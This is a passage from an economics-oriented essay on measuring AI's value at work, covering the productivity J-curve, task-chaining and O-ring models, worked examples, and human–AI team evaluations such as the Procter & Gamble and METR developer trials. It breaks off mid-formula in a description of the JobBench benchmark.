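Bresnahan later made the stronger claim that machines replace people mainly when one whole system of production displaces another. His *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) examines the commercial AI of the time, chiefly user interfaces and software that matches consumers with products. Businesses with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue already used this AI, yet in Bresnahan's account it had not taken over tasks from people. For example, Amazon's recommendation engine predicts what each shopper might buy next, but Amazon had no staff doing this by hand for millions of customers. When people shop online instead of in town,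 however, the town's shops need fewer assistants, even though no machine has learned to do a shop assistant's job. Customers may switch for the wider choice as much as for the price, and Bresnahan holds that a product's qualities drive this kind of substitution at least as much as cost does.

This weakens one argument for role-based tests, that displacement will show up first in existing jobs. An AI system could fail every test of a shop assistant's work and still be part of a business that puts shop assistants out of work.

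Bresnahan was writing before language models became good at office work, though, and his claim that AI does not replace people at the level of tasks is now out of date, since some workers in Epoch AI's survey delegate to AI instead of colleagues. The recommendation engine also gives weak support to the case for redesign, because Amazon could add it without changing much else in the company. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology, Bresnahan describes the early uses of AI as narrow but extremely profitable and argues that wider use across the economy still requires new inventions. So AI can be very profitable in some places without a redesign, but in most of the economy the gains may have to wait for one.

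### The productivity J-curve

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) contrast impressive advances in technology with disappointing productivity figures. They later proposed the productivity J-curve as an explanation. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to redesign processes, retrain workers and write new software. National statistics count the cost of this effort but mostly do not count the results as investment. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, or grows more slowly than it should, and rises later when the uncounted investment begins to increase output.

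Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the process, output falls to 90 units while the payroll stays the same. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, although the firm now has a better process. If all 100 workers use that process the next year and make 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third, which exaggerates the improvement because output is only 20% above the original 100 units. A graph of measured productivity over these years is shaped like a J.

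McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for such a curve in individual factories. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to performance records for tens of thousands of businesses. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly used for prediction and control, such as detecting faulty products with cameras.

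The first effect was negative. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjustment for many other differences between plants. But plants that expect to benefit from AI are more likely to adopt it, which could hide part of the loss. To account for this, the researchers used only the differences in adoption linked to whether a plant had reported a shortage of AI skills as a barrier, and estimated a far larger loss of roughly 44%.

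The larger figure applies only to plants whose decision depended on having the skills, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical of digitally advanced firms. It is also unstable, since in an April 2025 draft of the paper the loss was around 60 percentage points. Plants that report a skills shortage may differ from others in ways that affect productivity directly, which would bias the estimate. The researchers found losses with several methods, so the direction of the early effect is much better established than its size.

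Plants that already used AI by 2017 tended to do better afterwards. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5%. These results cover only businesses that survived, so they overstate how well adoption went for the average firm that tried it. The data also do not show when the gains overtook the losses.

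The J-curve theory is mainly about faulty measurement, but McElheran and colleagues also found signs of real disruption. Factories that used AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. Older plants fared worst, and about half of their productivity loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as tracking production targets. An evaluator who compares a redesigned workflow with an existing one should therefore make sure that the redesign keeps useful checks and that the existing workflow is well run.

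These results also suggest that a role score may not be a lower bound on what an organisation gains from AI. A firm can in principle keep its old process if AI does not help, but many manufacturers adopted AI voluntarily and lost productivity for a time. Role-based tests could therefore overestimate AI's benefits in its first few years in a firm and underestimate them in later years.

### How far the history applies to AI

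People who cite electricity chose the example already knowing that it had led to redesigned factories. According to Devine, the earlier change from water wheels to steam engines altered factory design far less, and manufacturers adopted steam mainly because it was available in more places and all year round, and for its direct cost. A test of the steam engine in the water wheel's job would therefore have been reasonably accurate. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a drop-in worker implies that AI will resemble steam in this respect.

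To estimate how often redesign matters, historians would need a list of promising technologies drawn up before anyone knew their effects. The usual lists of general-purpose technologies don't meet this need. David and Wright complain that these lists, which run from the waterwheel to lasers, have grown so long that the concept may be "getting out of hand". The history of electricity shows that a role-based test can miss most of a technology's value, but it doesn't establish how likely AI tests are to do the same.

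About forty years passed between the first factory motors and the productivity surge of the 1920s. If AI took that long, a test of existing jobs would be the better guide for planning the next few years. But the American delay may be a poor guide to timing. Much of it came from durable buildings and a shortage of cheap power, and firms can usually replace software sooner than a factory. Countries that electrified later could also copy existing designs, and by 1930 Japan's factories had moved to electric power more completely than America's. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David warned against taking the comparison between computers and electric motors too literally and stressed how much such transitions depend on particular circumstances.

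All this evidence is also limited to economic value. The motor on a loom in 1925 did much the same thing as a motor in a basement in 1895, and most of the improvement was in the factory. The history of factory layouts may therefore be little help in judging whether an AI model can write working malicious software. It becomes relevant when the feared result takes many steps, people and tools to produce, because the arrangement of the work then affects whether anyone can produce it. In that case, a model's failure in one existing role would be weak evidence that an organisation built around the model would also fail.

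AI might also shorten the delay by helping with the redesign. Unlike an electric motor, a language model can describe a process, suggest changes to it and write software to carry them out. Brookings' *Generative AI at the Crossroads* classes generative AI both as a general-purpose technology and as an invention that makes research more efficient, as the microscope did.

There are early signs that firms expect to organise work differently. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study of 1,820 listed US companies, compared job advertisements from the year before ChatGPT's release with those from the year after. At companies more exposed to generative AI, demand for coordination skills fell by 21.3% and demand for skills in dividing up tasks fell by 23%, relative to less exposed companies. The researchers treat this as a sign of what firms expected, since advertisements do not show whether a company has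 reorganised. Exposed companies may also have cut recruitment for other reasons.

If AI does speed up redesign, the forty-year delay is less reassuring for people who rely on role-based tests, because the gains those tests miss could arrive within the period they are trying to forecast. But designing a better process is only part of the work. Detroit's electricity company was lending manufacturers motors and giving them free engineering help in 1905, yet unit drive did not become the usual arrangement until the 1920s.

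## The case for redesigned work from the economics of task sequences

The history of electricity shows that redesign can be very valuable, but calculating its value for a particular piece of work requires a model, and some economic models of automation can be used for this. The most widely used one treats each task separately, much as role-based tests do. Newer models link the tasks, so the value of AI in one step depends on who does the steps around it.

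### The standard task model

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane sorted tasks by whether they are routine and whether they are mental or manual. They argued, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), that automation replaces people in routine tasks and makes them more useful in the others. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built a theory of production on this idea, in which each task goes to whichever of people and machines can do it more cheaply. Suppose a worker costs *W* an hour and completes *l* units of a task in that time, while a machine costs *R* an hour and completes *k* units. The machine gets the task if

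*R* / *k* < *W* / *l*.

The economist Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the new tasks technology creates can offset those it takes from people. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2026) also treat as separate cases technologies that make people or machines more productive at the tasks they already have.

Looking at the tasks within each occupation was a clear improvement on asking whether a whole occupation is safe. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* reports that when researchers accounted for the mix of tasks, estimates of the share of jobs at high risk of automation fell to between 9% and 14% across the OECD countries.

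However, the model mostly leaves out how tasks affect one another inside a firm. It assumes that automating one task can change wages and the demand for other tasks, but not how long the next task takes or how well anyone does it. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas considers this assumption almost certainly wrong for most jobs. A cook who follows most of a recipe, for example, may still ruin the dish. Researchers who use exposure scores make the same assumption when they treat the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up as AI's effect on the job.

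Role-based tests mostly share it. In GDPval, every task stands alone. To estimate savings, Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who reviews the model's output after every task, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and eventually does the task by hand if it still falls short.

GDPval lets the model take many steps within a task, so the assumption of independence applies only between tasks. But the boundaries between those tasks come from existing jobs. The test cannot show what would happen if the output of one task went into the next without anyone reading it.

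### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that has to complete a fixed sequence of steps and can assign each one to a person or to AI. If AI does a single step between two human ones, a person has to check the output. AI can also do several neighbouring steps, which the paper calls a chain. It can then pass its work from one step to the next, and a person checks only the last output.

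They give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist could ask AI for the report and let it find the data and run the analysis along the way, so these three steps would require only one check.

Suppose a person needs time *m* to do a step, prompting the AI and checking one attempt takes time *c*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. The worker repeats the attempt until it succeeds, which takes 1/*q* attempts on average. An AI step therefore takes an average time of *c*/*q*, and the firm uses AI if this is less than *m*. For a single step, this is the same rule as in the task model.

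A chain succeeds only if every step in it succeeds. If it runs from step *a* to step *b*, its expected cost is

*c*<sub>b</sub> / (*q*<sub>a</sub> × … × *q*<sub>b</sub>).

The formula includes checking time only for the last step. Each additional step makes the chain more likely to fail but doesn't require another check. Giving a middle step back to a person would split the chain in two and add a check. Leaving that step to AI can therefore save time overall, even when the step on its own would take less time if a person did it.

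In the paper's main example, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time. Using AI for that step alone would take nearly twice as long as doing it by hand. Yet having AI do all three steps in a chain takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step is assigned separately to the person or AI, whichever is faster. Much of the time saved comes from the first step, which takes a person 25 units to do and just as long to check. AI gets that step right 95% of the time, and nobody checks it separately when it is part of a chain.

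### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up, not taken from the paper. An analyst spends 60 minutes collecting figures from several companies, 20 minutes converting them to the same accounting definitions, and 60 minutes writing a summary. AI succeeds at these steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, and 0.9, and each check takes 15 minutes.

If the analyst considers each step separately, AI should do the first and third, at 15/0.9 = 16.7 minutes each. The middle step would take 15/0.7 = 21.4 minutes with AI and 20 minutes by hand, so the analyst keeps it. The total is 53.3 minutes. If AI does all three steps in one chain, it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567, and the total is 15/0.567 = 26.5 minutes.

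Having AI do the full chain takes less of the analyst's time as long as its success rate on the middle step is above about 35%. But when that step is considered alone, using AI saves time only if its success rate is above 75%. Between those rates, an evaluator who tested the steps separately would recommend keeping a person in the middle, even though the full chain would take less of the analyst's time.

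So far the example has assumed that checks catch every mistake. Suppose instead that they miss a fifth of bad outputs but never reject a good one. The share of accepted outputs that are bad is then

0.2(1 − *q*) / (*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the success rate of the step or chain. The table assumes that the analyst makes no mistakes when working by hand.

| Arrangement | Minutes with perfect checks | Minutes if checks miss a fifth of bad outputs | Accepted reports with an error |
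|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 140 | 140 | 0% |
| AI does steps 1 and 3, each with a check | 53.3 | 52.6 | 4% |
| AI chains steps 1 and 2, then does step 3 with its own check | 40.5 | 37.6 | 12% |
| AI chains all three steps | 26.5 | 22.9 | 13% |

The full chain saves the most time but lets through about three times as many bad reports as the step-by-step arrangement. Imperfect checks also make the full chain look faster, because the analyst accepts some bad reports instead of sending them back.

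*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes weighing time against errors by dividing the time saved by the increase in errors. The result is the longest an error can take to fix before the faster method stops being worthwhile. Here the full chain saves about 30 minutes per report compared with the step-by-step arrangement, but lets through about nine more bad reports per hundred. It is therefore worthwhile only if a bad report takes less than about five and a half hours to fix. The extra errors might be acceptable for an internal briefing, but probably not for figures that go to a regulator.

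How often a check misses errors can also depend on how many errors the checker expects. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told that the writer made a tenth of its actual number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment involved no human reviewers, though people with too much to review may also check less.

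Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking the end of a chain takes no longer than checking the last step alone. In the example, the check could double to 30 minutes before the chain lost its advantage. But if the analyst had to collect the figures again to know whether the summary was right, the check would take more than an hour.

The model also assumes that a failed attempt does not make the next one more likely to fail. An AI system that misunderstands an accounting definition may misunderstand it every time, so retrying may only waste the analyst's time. But the same unclear source document might cause all three steps to fail together. The chain's chance of success would then be higher than 0.567, because multiplying the three probabilities treats the failures as unrelated.

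The time spent checking output limits how much even a perfect AI system can speed up work. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. But Lijo points out that the GDPval paper estimates a speedup of between 1.12 and 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. He calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times. If one review of the same length could cover three tasks in a row, the limit would rise to 10.8 times. A test in which experts review each task separately cannot show this gain or whether the single review would be good enough.

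### Why the order of steps matters

Two workflows with the same steps in a different order can benefit from AI by different amounts. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, using no AI is fastest, and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24.2.

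In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Kristin Burnham reports the researchers' comparison of lecturing with tutoring. The two involve similar tasks, but a lecturer prepares much of the material in advance, so AI can do several steps in a row. A tutor keeps going back and forth with the student, which gives AI fewer chances to do that. An exposure score that only counted tasks could rate the two jobs the same.

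To measure this, Demirer and colleagues developed a fragmentation index. In theory, it combines the cost and reliability of every step. For real data they use a simpler version. If a workflow has *m* steps, of which *k* are suitable for AI and form *r* separate runs, then

fragmentation = (*m* − *k* + *r*) / *m*.

A workflow with five steps, two of them suitable for AI, scores 4/5 = 0.8 if those two are adjacent and 5/5 = 1 if they are separated. A workflow with no suitable steps also scores 1, so the index is useful only for comparing workflows with similar shares of suitable steps.

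Fragmentation gives firms a reason to change the order of work, but the model takes the sequence of steps as fixed and assumes that none of them disappear. It therefore leaves out the kind of redesign that produced most of the savings in Ford's accounts payable department, which eliminated the need to match invoices. Its estimates of the gain from reorganising are conservative in this respect, even if they are too optimistic about checks.

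### Sudden changes as AI improves

As AI becomes more reliable, the cheapest arrangement can stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. Demirer and colleagues show this with two steps, one easy for AI and one hard. They measure AI's general quality on a scale from 0 to 1. AI's success rate equals this quality on the easy step and its eleventh power on the hard step.

When quality is below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and the time falls slowly to 10.3. Above 0.92, it chains both steps, and the time falls to 4 as quality reaches 1. Raising quality from 0.92 to 1 saves more time than raising it from 0.5 to 0.92.

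At the threshold, the old and new arrangements take the same total time, but who does the hard step changes suddenly, and so does the value of each further improvement. Role-based scores could therefore rise steadily while firms use AI in much the same way, until a small further rise leads them to reorganise.

Demirer and colleagues link this pattern to the productivity J-curve. Shahidi, one of the paper's five authors, told Burnham that the costs of adopting AI outweigh the gains until a firm reaches the threshold. In the formal model, however, productivity never falls, because a firm can always decline to use AI and reorganising costs nothing. The model can therefore explain a slow start, but not the initial losses that McElheran and colleagues found in factories.

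Finding the best arrangement doesn't require trying every possibility. Let *C*(*j*) be the lowest cost of completing the first *j* steps, with *C*(0) = 0. Then

*C*(*j*) = min { *C*(*j* − 1) + *m*<sub>j</sub>, min over *i* < *j* of [ *C*(*i*) + *c*<sub>j</sub> / (*q*<sub>i+1</sub> × … × *q*<sub>j</sub>) ] }.

Either a person does step *j* by hand, or step *j* ends a chain that began just after step *i*. A computer can work through the sequence from the beginning and reuse each result. Getting the inputs is harder for an evaluator, because the formula requires AI's success rate, the human time and the checking time for every step, while role-based tests usually report one score for the finished work.

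### Hand-offs and the boundaries of jobs

Everything so far belongs to what Demirer and colleagues call the short run, when the firm decides where to use AI but keeps its existing jobs and wages. In the long run it can also redraw the jobs. They assume that a job's wage is proportional to all the skills it requires, so the cost of a job is

(total skill) × (time for its tasks + time to hand the work on).

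Splitting a job saves money because nobody is paid for skills they are not using, but workers then have to explain the work to whoever does the next part. This is why professors wipe their own whiteboards. A cleaner is paid less per minute, but stopping a lecture to find one would take longer than wiping the board.

In the paper's example, three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2. If hand-offs are free, three specialists are cheapest, at a cost of 9. With a long hand-off after the first task and a short one after the second, giving the first two tasks to one worker costs 18, slightly less than the 18.5 for three specialists.

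Suppose AI now does the first task and checking its output requires a skill of only 1, while all the times stay the same. Three jobs would cost 10.5 and two would cost 11, so it becomes cheaper to split the work again. With other numbers, AI could favour broader jobs, because a worker who needs fewer skills for each task can take on more tasks at the same wage. Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

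*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) also models the boundaries of jobs, and finds that when technology improves gradually, the tasks in each job usually shift gradually too. Sudden changes happen when a machine has standardised interfaces, so that anyone can pass work to it, or when the number of jobs changes. If operating the machine requires knowledge of the surrounding work, automation can make a job broader instead of splitting it.

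Gans adds that AI could make hand-offs easier by helping the next worker understand what has already happened. Firms might then group tasks into different jobs even though AI had not taken over any of the tasks. This is a particular problem for role-based tests, because testing whether AI can do each task would miss the effect completely.

### What the data show so far

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the short-run model. For most of this work, they used O\*NET tasks, Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks language models could speed up, and Anthropic's records of the tasks people bring to its Claude chatbot. O\*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

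They also used a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners themselves had recorded the order of the steps. The catalogue has 13,482 steps but no data on AI use, so they gave each step the label of the most similar O\*NET task. Only 4% of the steps received a label showing AI use, compared with 13% of O\*NET tasks.

**Tasks done with AI tend to cluster.** They appeared next to each other more often than in 1,000 random rearrangements. The average run of consecutive AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long in the O\*NET data and 1.16 steps long in the business processes, so most runs were a single task or step. Neighbouring steps tend to resemble each other, so some clustering would appear even if nobody were trying to reduce the number of checks.

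The second test deals with part of that problem by comparing similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before or after it did. Adjusting for the occupation group or the type of activity reduced the difference to between 4 and 6 points. Tasks two places away made almost no difference after the adjustments. This result is the closest match to the theory, but it relies entirely on the task order that GPT-5-mini produced, because the business processes had too few similar steps to compare.

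Among business processes with the same share of steps suitable for AI, those with more scattered suitable steps used less AI. An increase of one standard deviation in this fragmentation went with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in AI use. In the O\*NET data, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. They suggest that fragmentation is easier to detect where people have recorded the real order of steps. That is plausible, but the O\*NET data also have much poorer labels for AI use.

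The researchers did check the generated order. Their results held across ten prompts, and the same method recovered much of the known order in the business processes and in eight logs of real work. A more basic problem is that an occupation is not a workflow, so a bookkeeper's varied tasks may have no correct order for a language model to recover.

Anthropic's records also do not show whether people skip intermediate checks. They classify tasks without regard to their place in a workflow, so two neighbouring tasks could both involve AI even if a person carefully checks each one. The tests are consistent with chaining but do not establish that it happens, and Demirer and colleagues present the results as associations, not effects. None of the tests covers whether jobs have been redrawn, and the researchers think too little time has passed for that.

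### When one weak step limits the whole

The O-ring model gives a different reason to doubt scores based on separate tasks. Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993 and named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the value of the output is the product of the quality of every task, so one task done very badly can make the output nearly worthless even if the others are done well. A small improvement raises output most when it is made to the weakest task.

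Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Imas goes through the algebra on the assumption that quality is proportional to time. Suppose a job has three tasks, each of quality 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine then does one of them at quality *θ*. The worker has 50% more time for each of the other two, and output becomes

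*θ* × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25*θ*.

Output rises if *θ* is above 0.44, so a machine less than half as good as the worker could still raise it. This is probably too optimistic for most work, because extra time on a task usually helps less and less. But it shows why a machine's score on one task is a poor measure of its value to the job.

Like chaining, the O-ring model can produce sudden changes, because automating one task changes the return to automating others. A firm may therefore adopt several tools together even if each tool improves gradually. Imas adds that firms have the most reason to automate the last human task in a job. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of 20 tasks still has to pay someone to do the other 19, while the same spending on the only remaining task eliminates the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about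 management consultants, who have higher exposure scores.

In the chaining model, every accepted result is good enough and the firm saves time, while in the O-ring model, the worker's time is fixed and the firm gets better work. In the accounting example, the analyst would no longer convert definitions under chaining. Under O-ring assumptions, the analyst might keep that step and spend some of the time saved elsewhere on doing it better. Chaining seems more realistic for work that either passes or fails, such as matching a payment to an order. The O-ring model suits legal strategy or research, where more attention can keep improving the result.

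This makes it hard to correct a role-based score with a fixed allowance for redesign. If chaining is the main effect, separate task scores underestimate how many steps firms will give to AI. If the O-ring effect is stronger, adding up those scores overestimates how many people will lose their jobs, as Gans and Goldfarb argue about exposure indices. Both effects could occur in the same firm.

Trammell (2026) points out in *Workflows and Automation* that tasks are also linked because doing one can make a worker better at the next. Automating the first few tasks may then have little effect, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. This could also be a problem for chains. The analyst who checks the final summary may recognize a wrong figure only because of years spent collecting figures by hand, and the chaining model does not account for that knowledge fading.

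## The case for testing people and AI together

The analyst in the accounting example still had to prompt the AI and check its work, so the quality of the report depended on both. Some researchers conclude that evaluators should test the two together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call this a centaur evaluation, after the half-human, half-horse creature.

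Supporters of human–AI team tests say that they measure AI's usefulness better than solo tests do, and that they would encourage developers to build AI that helps people instead of replacing them. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, an economist who wants better forecasts needs only the claim about measurement. That claim also has more evidence behind it.

### Scoring by computing budget and human time

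A centaur evaluation has to specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how the tester scores the result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page on Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project, borrows the scoring from the economics of production. If *K* is the computing budget, *L* is minutes of human time and *Y* is performance on the task, then AI system *i* has the function

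*Y* = *f*<sub>i</sub>(*K*, *L*).

A solo test records only the AI's score on its own, *f*<sub>i</sub>(*K*, 0). Subtracting the person's score without AI, *f*<sub>i</sub>(0, *L*), from the team's score gives the uplift, which is how much the AI improves the person's work. The tester can also report how much each extra minute of human time adds.

In a made-up example, System A writes a decent draft that is hard to correct, and scores 60 + 0.2*L. System B asks useful questions and shows its working, and scores 40 + 0.8*L. A larger computing budget adds 15 points to A's score and nothing to B's.

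| Human time | A, small computing budget | A, large computing budget | B, either budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75 | 40 |
| 20 minutes | 64 | 79 | 56 |
| 60 minutes | 72 | 87 | 88 |

A solo test would rank A first at either computing budget. With the small budget, B becomes the better choice once a person can spend more than 33 minutes on the task. With the large budget, the threshold is about 58 minutes. If a person working alone for an hour would score 70, an hour with B adds 18 points, while an hour with A on the small budget adds 2.

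Rankings can also change with the budget in practice. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the amount of money at which AI and people achieve the same improvement on a problem. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI agents working to speed up the training of a small language model had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Above those amounts, human labour achieved more for the same money. METR also drew a curve for people using AI, but it was hypothetical.

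### Do solo scores predict team scores?

Haupt and Brynjolfsson are still preparing their own evaluations, so the evidence comes from other researchers. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models do seven work tasks alone with how well they help a weaker model do them. The assistant wrote guidance, the weaker model produced the work, and a panel of AI judges compared the results without knowing which model had helped. The models' rankings when working alone and when assisting were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best assistant.

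The guidance often made the weaker model's work worse. On three tasks, the model did better with no help than with help from any assistant, and only one assistant improved its work on average. But a person might ignore bad advice or ask a follow-up question, so these results are only indirect evidence about human teams.

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested 45 experienced programmers. AI alone solved 0.67% of the problems, programmers alone 18.89%, and programmers with AI 31.11%. But the researchers chose types of problem that AI rarely solved alone, accepting a type only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its versions and every other leading model they tried solved at most 10%. They also made the problems tedious to solve by hand. The results show that people and AI can complement each other on some work, but not how common such work is.

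### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, run between May and July 2024. Participants spent a day developing a proposal, such as a new product or package, to address a real problem in their business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Those given the tool received an hour of training.

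Experts then graded the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which group had written them. The table gives the average difference from people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| Group | Number of proposals' authors | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 people | 0 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 pairs | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 people | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 126 pairs | +0.39 |

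If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average proposal ahead of about 64% of those by people working alone without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, using half the human time. AI also supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, while people with AI wrote more balanced proposals. Comparing AI's work with one employee's would not have revealed this effect.

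The experiment did not test AI alone, so it cannot show how much the people added to what GPT-4 would have written by itself. The proposals written with AI were also much longer, which may have impressed the graders. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24).

### METR's trials with software developers

METR measured time instead of quality. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers provided 246 tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

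Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points on average, so asking them would have given the wrong answer. Testing the same tools without the developers would also have missed the slowdown, because it would not have recorded the developers' time.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, though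 METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. In Haupt and Brynjolfsson's terms, the study fixes *Y* and compares the *L* that each system requires. It shows the newer model's benefit over the older one on a single task, but not the benefit of either over no AI.

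Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate the value of AI. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, though the project hardly needed one. The 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust these self-reports, but the difference between speed and value still matters for team tests, because a test that assigns the tasks can't measure how AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

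### Problems with testing teams

A team's score depends on the people in it. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the follow-up data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 25% for the developer who gained most. Two laboratories could therefore get different scores for the same model by recruiting different people. Experience matters too. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, earlier studies found that teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone. The institute's researchers, who led a reanalysis, consider that conclusion too pessimistic because it underestimated how much people learn. A test that lasts one afternoon could also underestimate this learning.

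Testers can account for differences between people by recruiting more of them and randomly assigning them to models, but this takes money and time. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest using cheap tests of the AI alone to screen models, simulated people to try out ways of working together, and real participants only when a system is close to release or a new field needs a baseline. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show less fatigue, bias and variety than real people do.

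Results also go out of date quickly. The Procter & Gamble study appeared in a journal in June 2026, about two years after the experiment, and by then companies had released several generations of models stronger than GPT-4. METR measured the 19% slowdown with tools from the first half of 2025 and now believes that AI speeds developers up. CentaurEval's problems will go out of date once AI can solve them without a person.

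The most serious limitation of a team score in an autonomy evaluation is that it is a poor measure of what AI does with hardly any human involvement. In the made-up example, B looks slightly better than A after an hour of human help, even with the large computing budget, but A does far better without any help. A tester who wants to know what an agent can do overnight with one instruction has to measure it with *L* close to zero. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and would keep solo tests, for example for self-driving cars. They also point out that tests of whether AI could help someone design a biological weapon are already team tests in effect, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate that risk.

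A test of people working with AI can still be a test of existing work. The Procter & Gamble and METR experiments changed who or what took part but left the tasks much as they were. Procter & Gamble's staff followed a process modelled on the company's usual one, and the developers in METR's study worked on tasks from their existing projects.

### Would team tests lead to better AI?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence what AI researchers work on, so tests of whether AI can match a person encourage developers to build replacements for people. Developers then have less reason to work on abilities such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty or helping the user learn. The paper cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI system more accurate on its own can make a team of people and AI less effective, because people struggle to predict how a more complex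 system will behave.

The proposed first test would use real problems from open-source software projects and compare people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. Testers would also measure participants' unaided skill before and after, to help show whether people who rely on AI lose the knowledge they need to check its work.

*JobBench* tries to steer developers by its choice of tasks. It uses WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the O\*NET tasks in their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them over. The researchers kept occupations with an average above 3, ranked them by total wages and arrived at 35. Reporters, for instance, wanted help with checking facts. In one of the resulting assignments, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance and identifies the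 communities at risk, whereas in GDPval it edits an article from sources that someone has already collected.

The benchmark has 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set, and 4,631 yes-or-no criteria. The researchers put related criteria into groups, and an agent earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. If *w*<sub>r</sub> is the weight of group *r*, and *z*<sub>r</sub> is 1 when the agent meets all its criteria and 0 otherwise, the score for a task is

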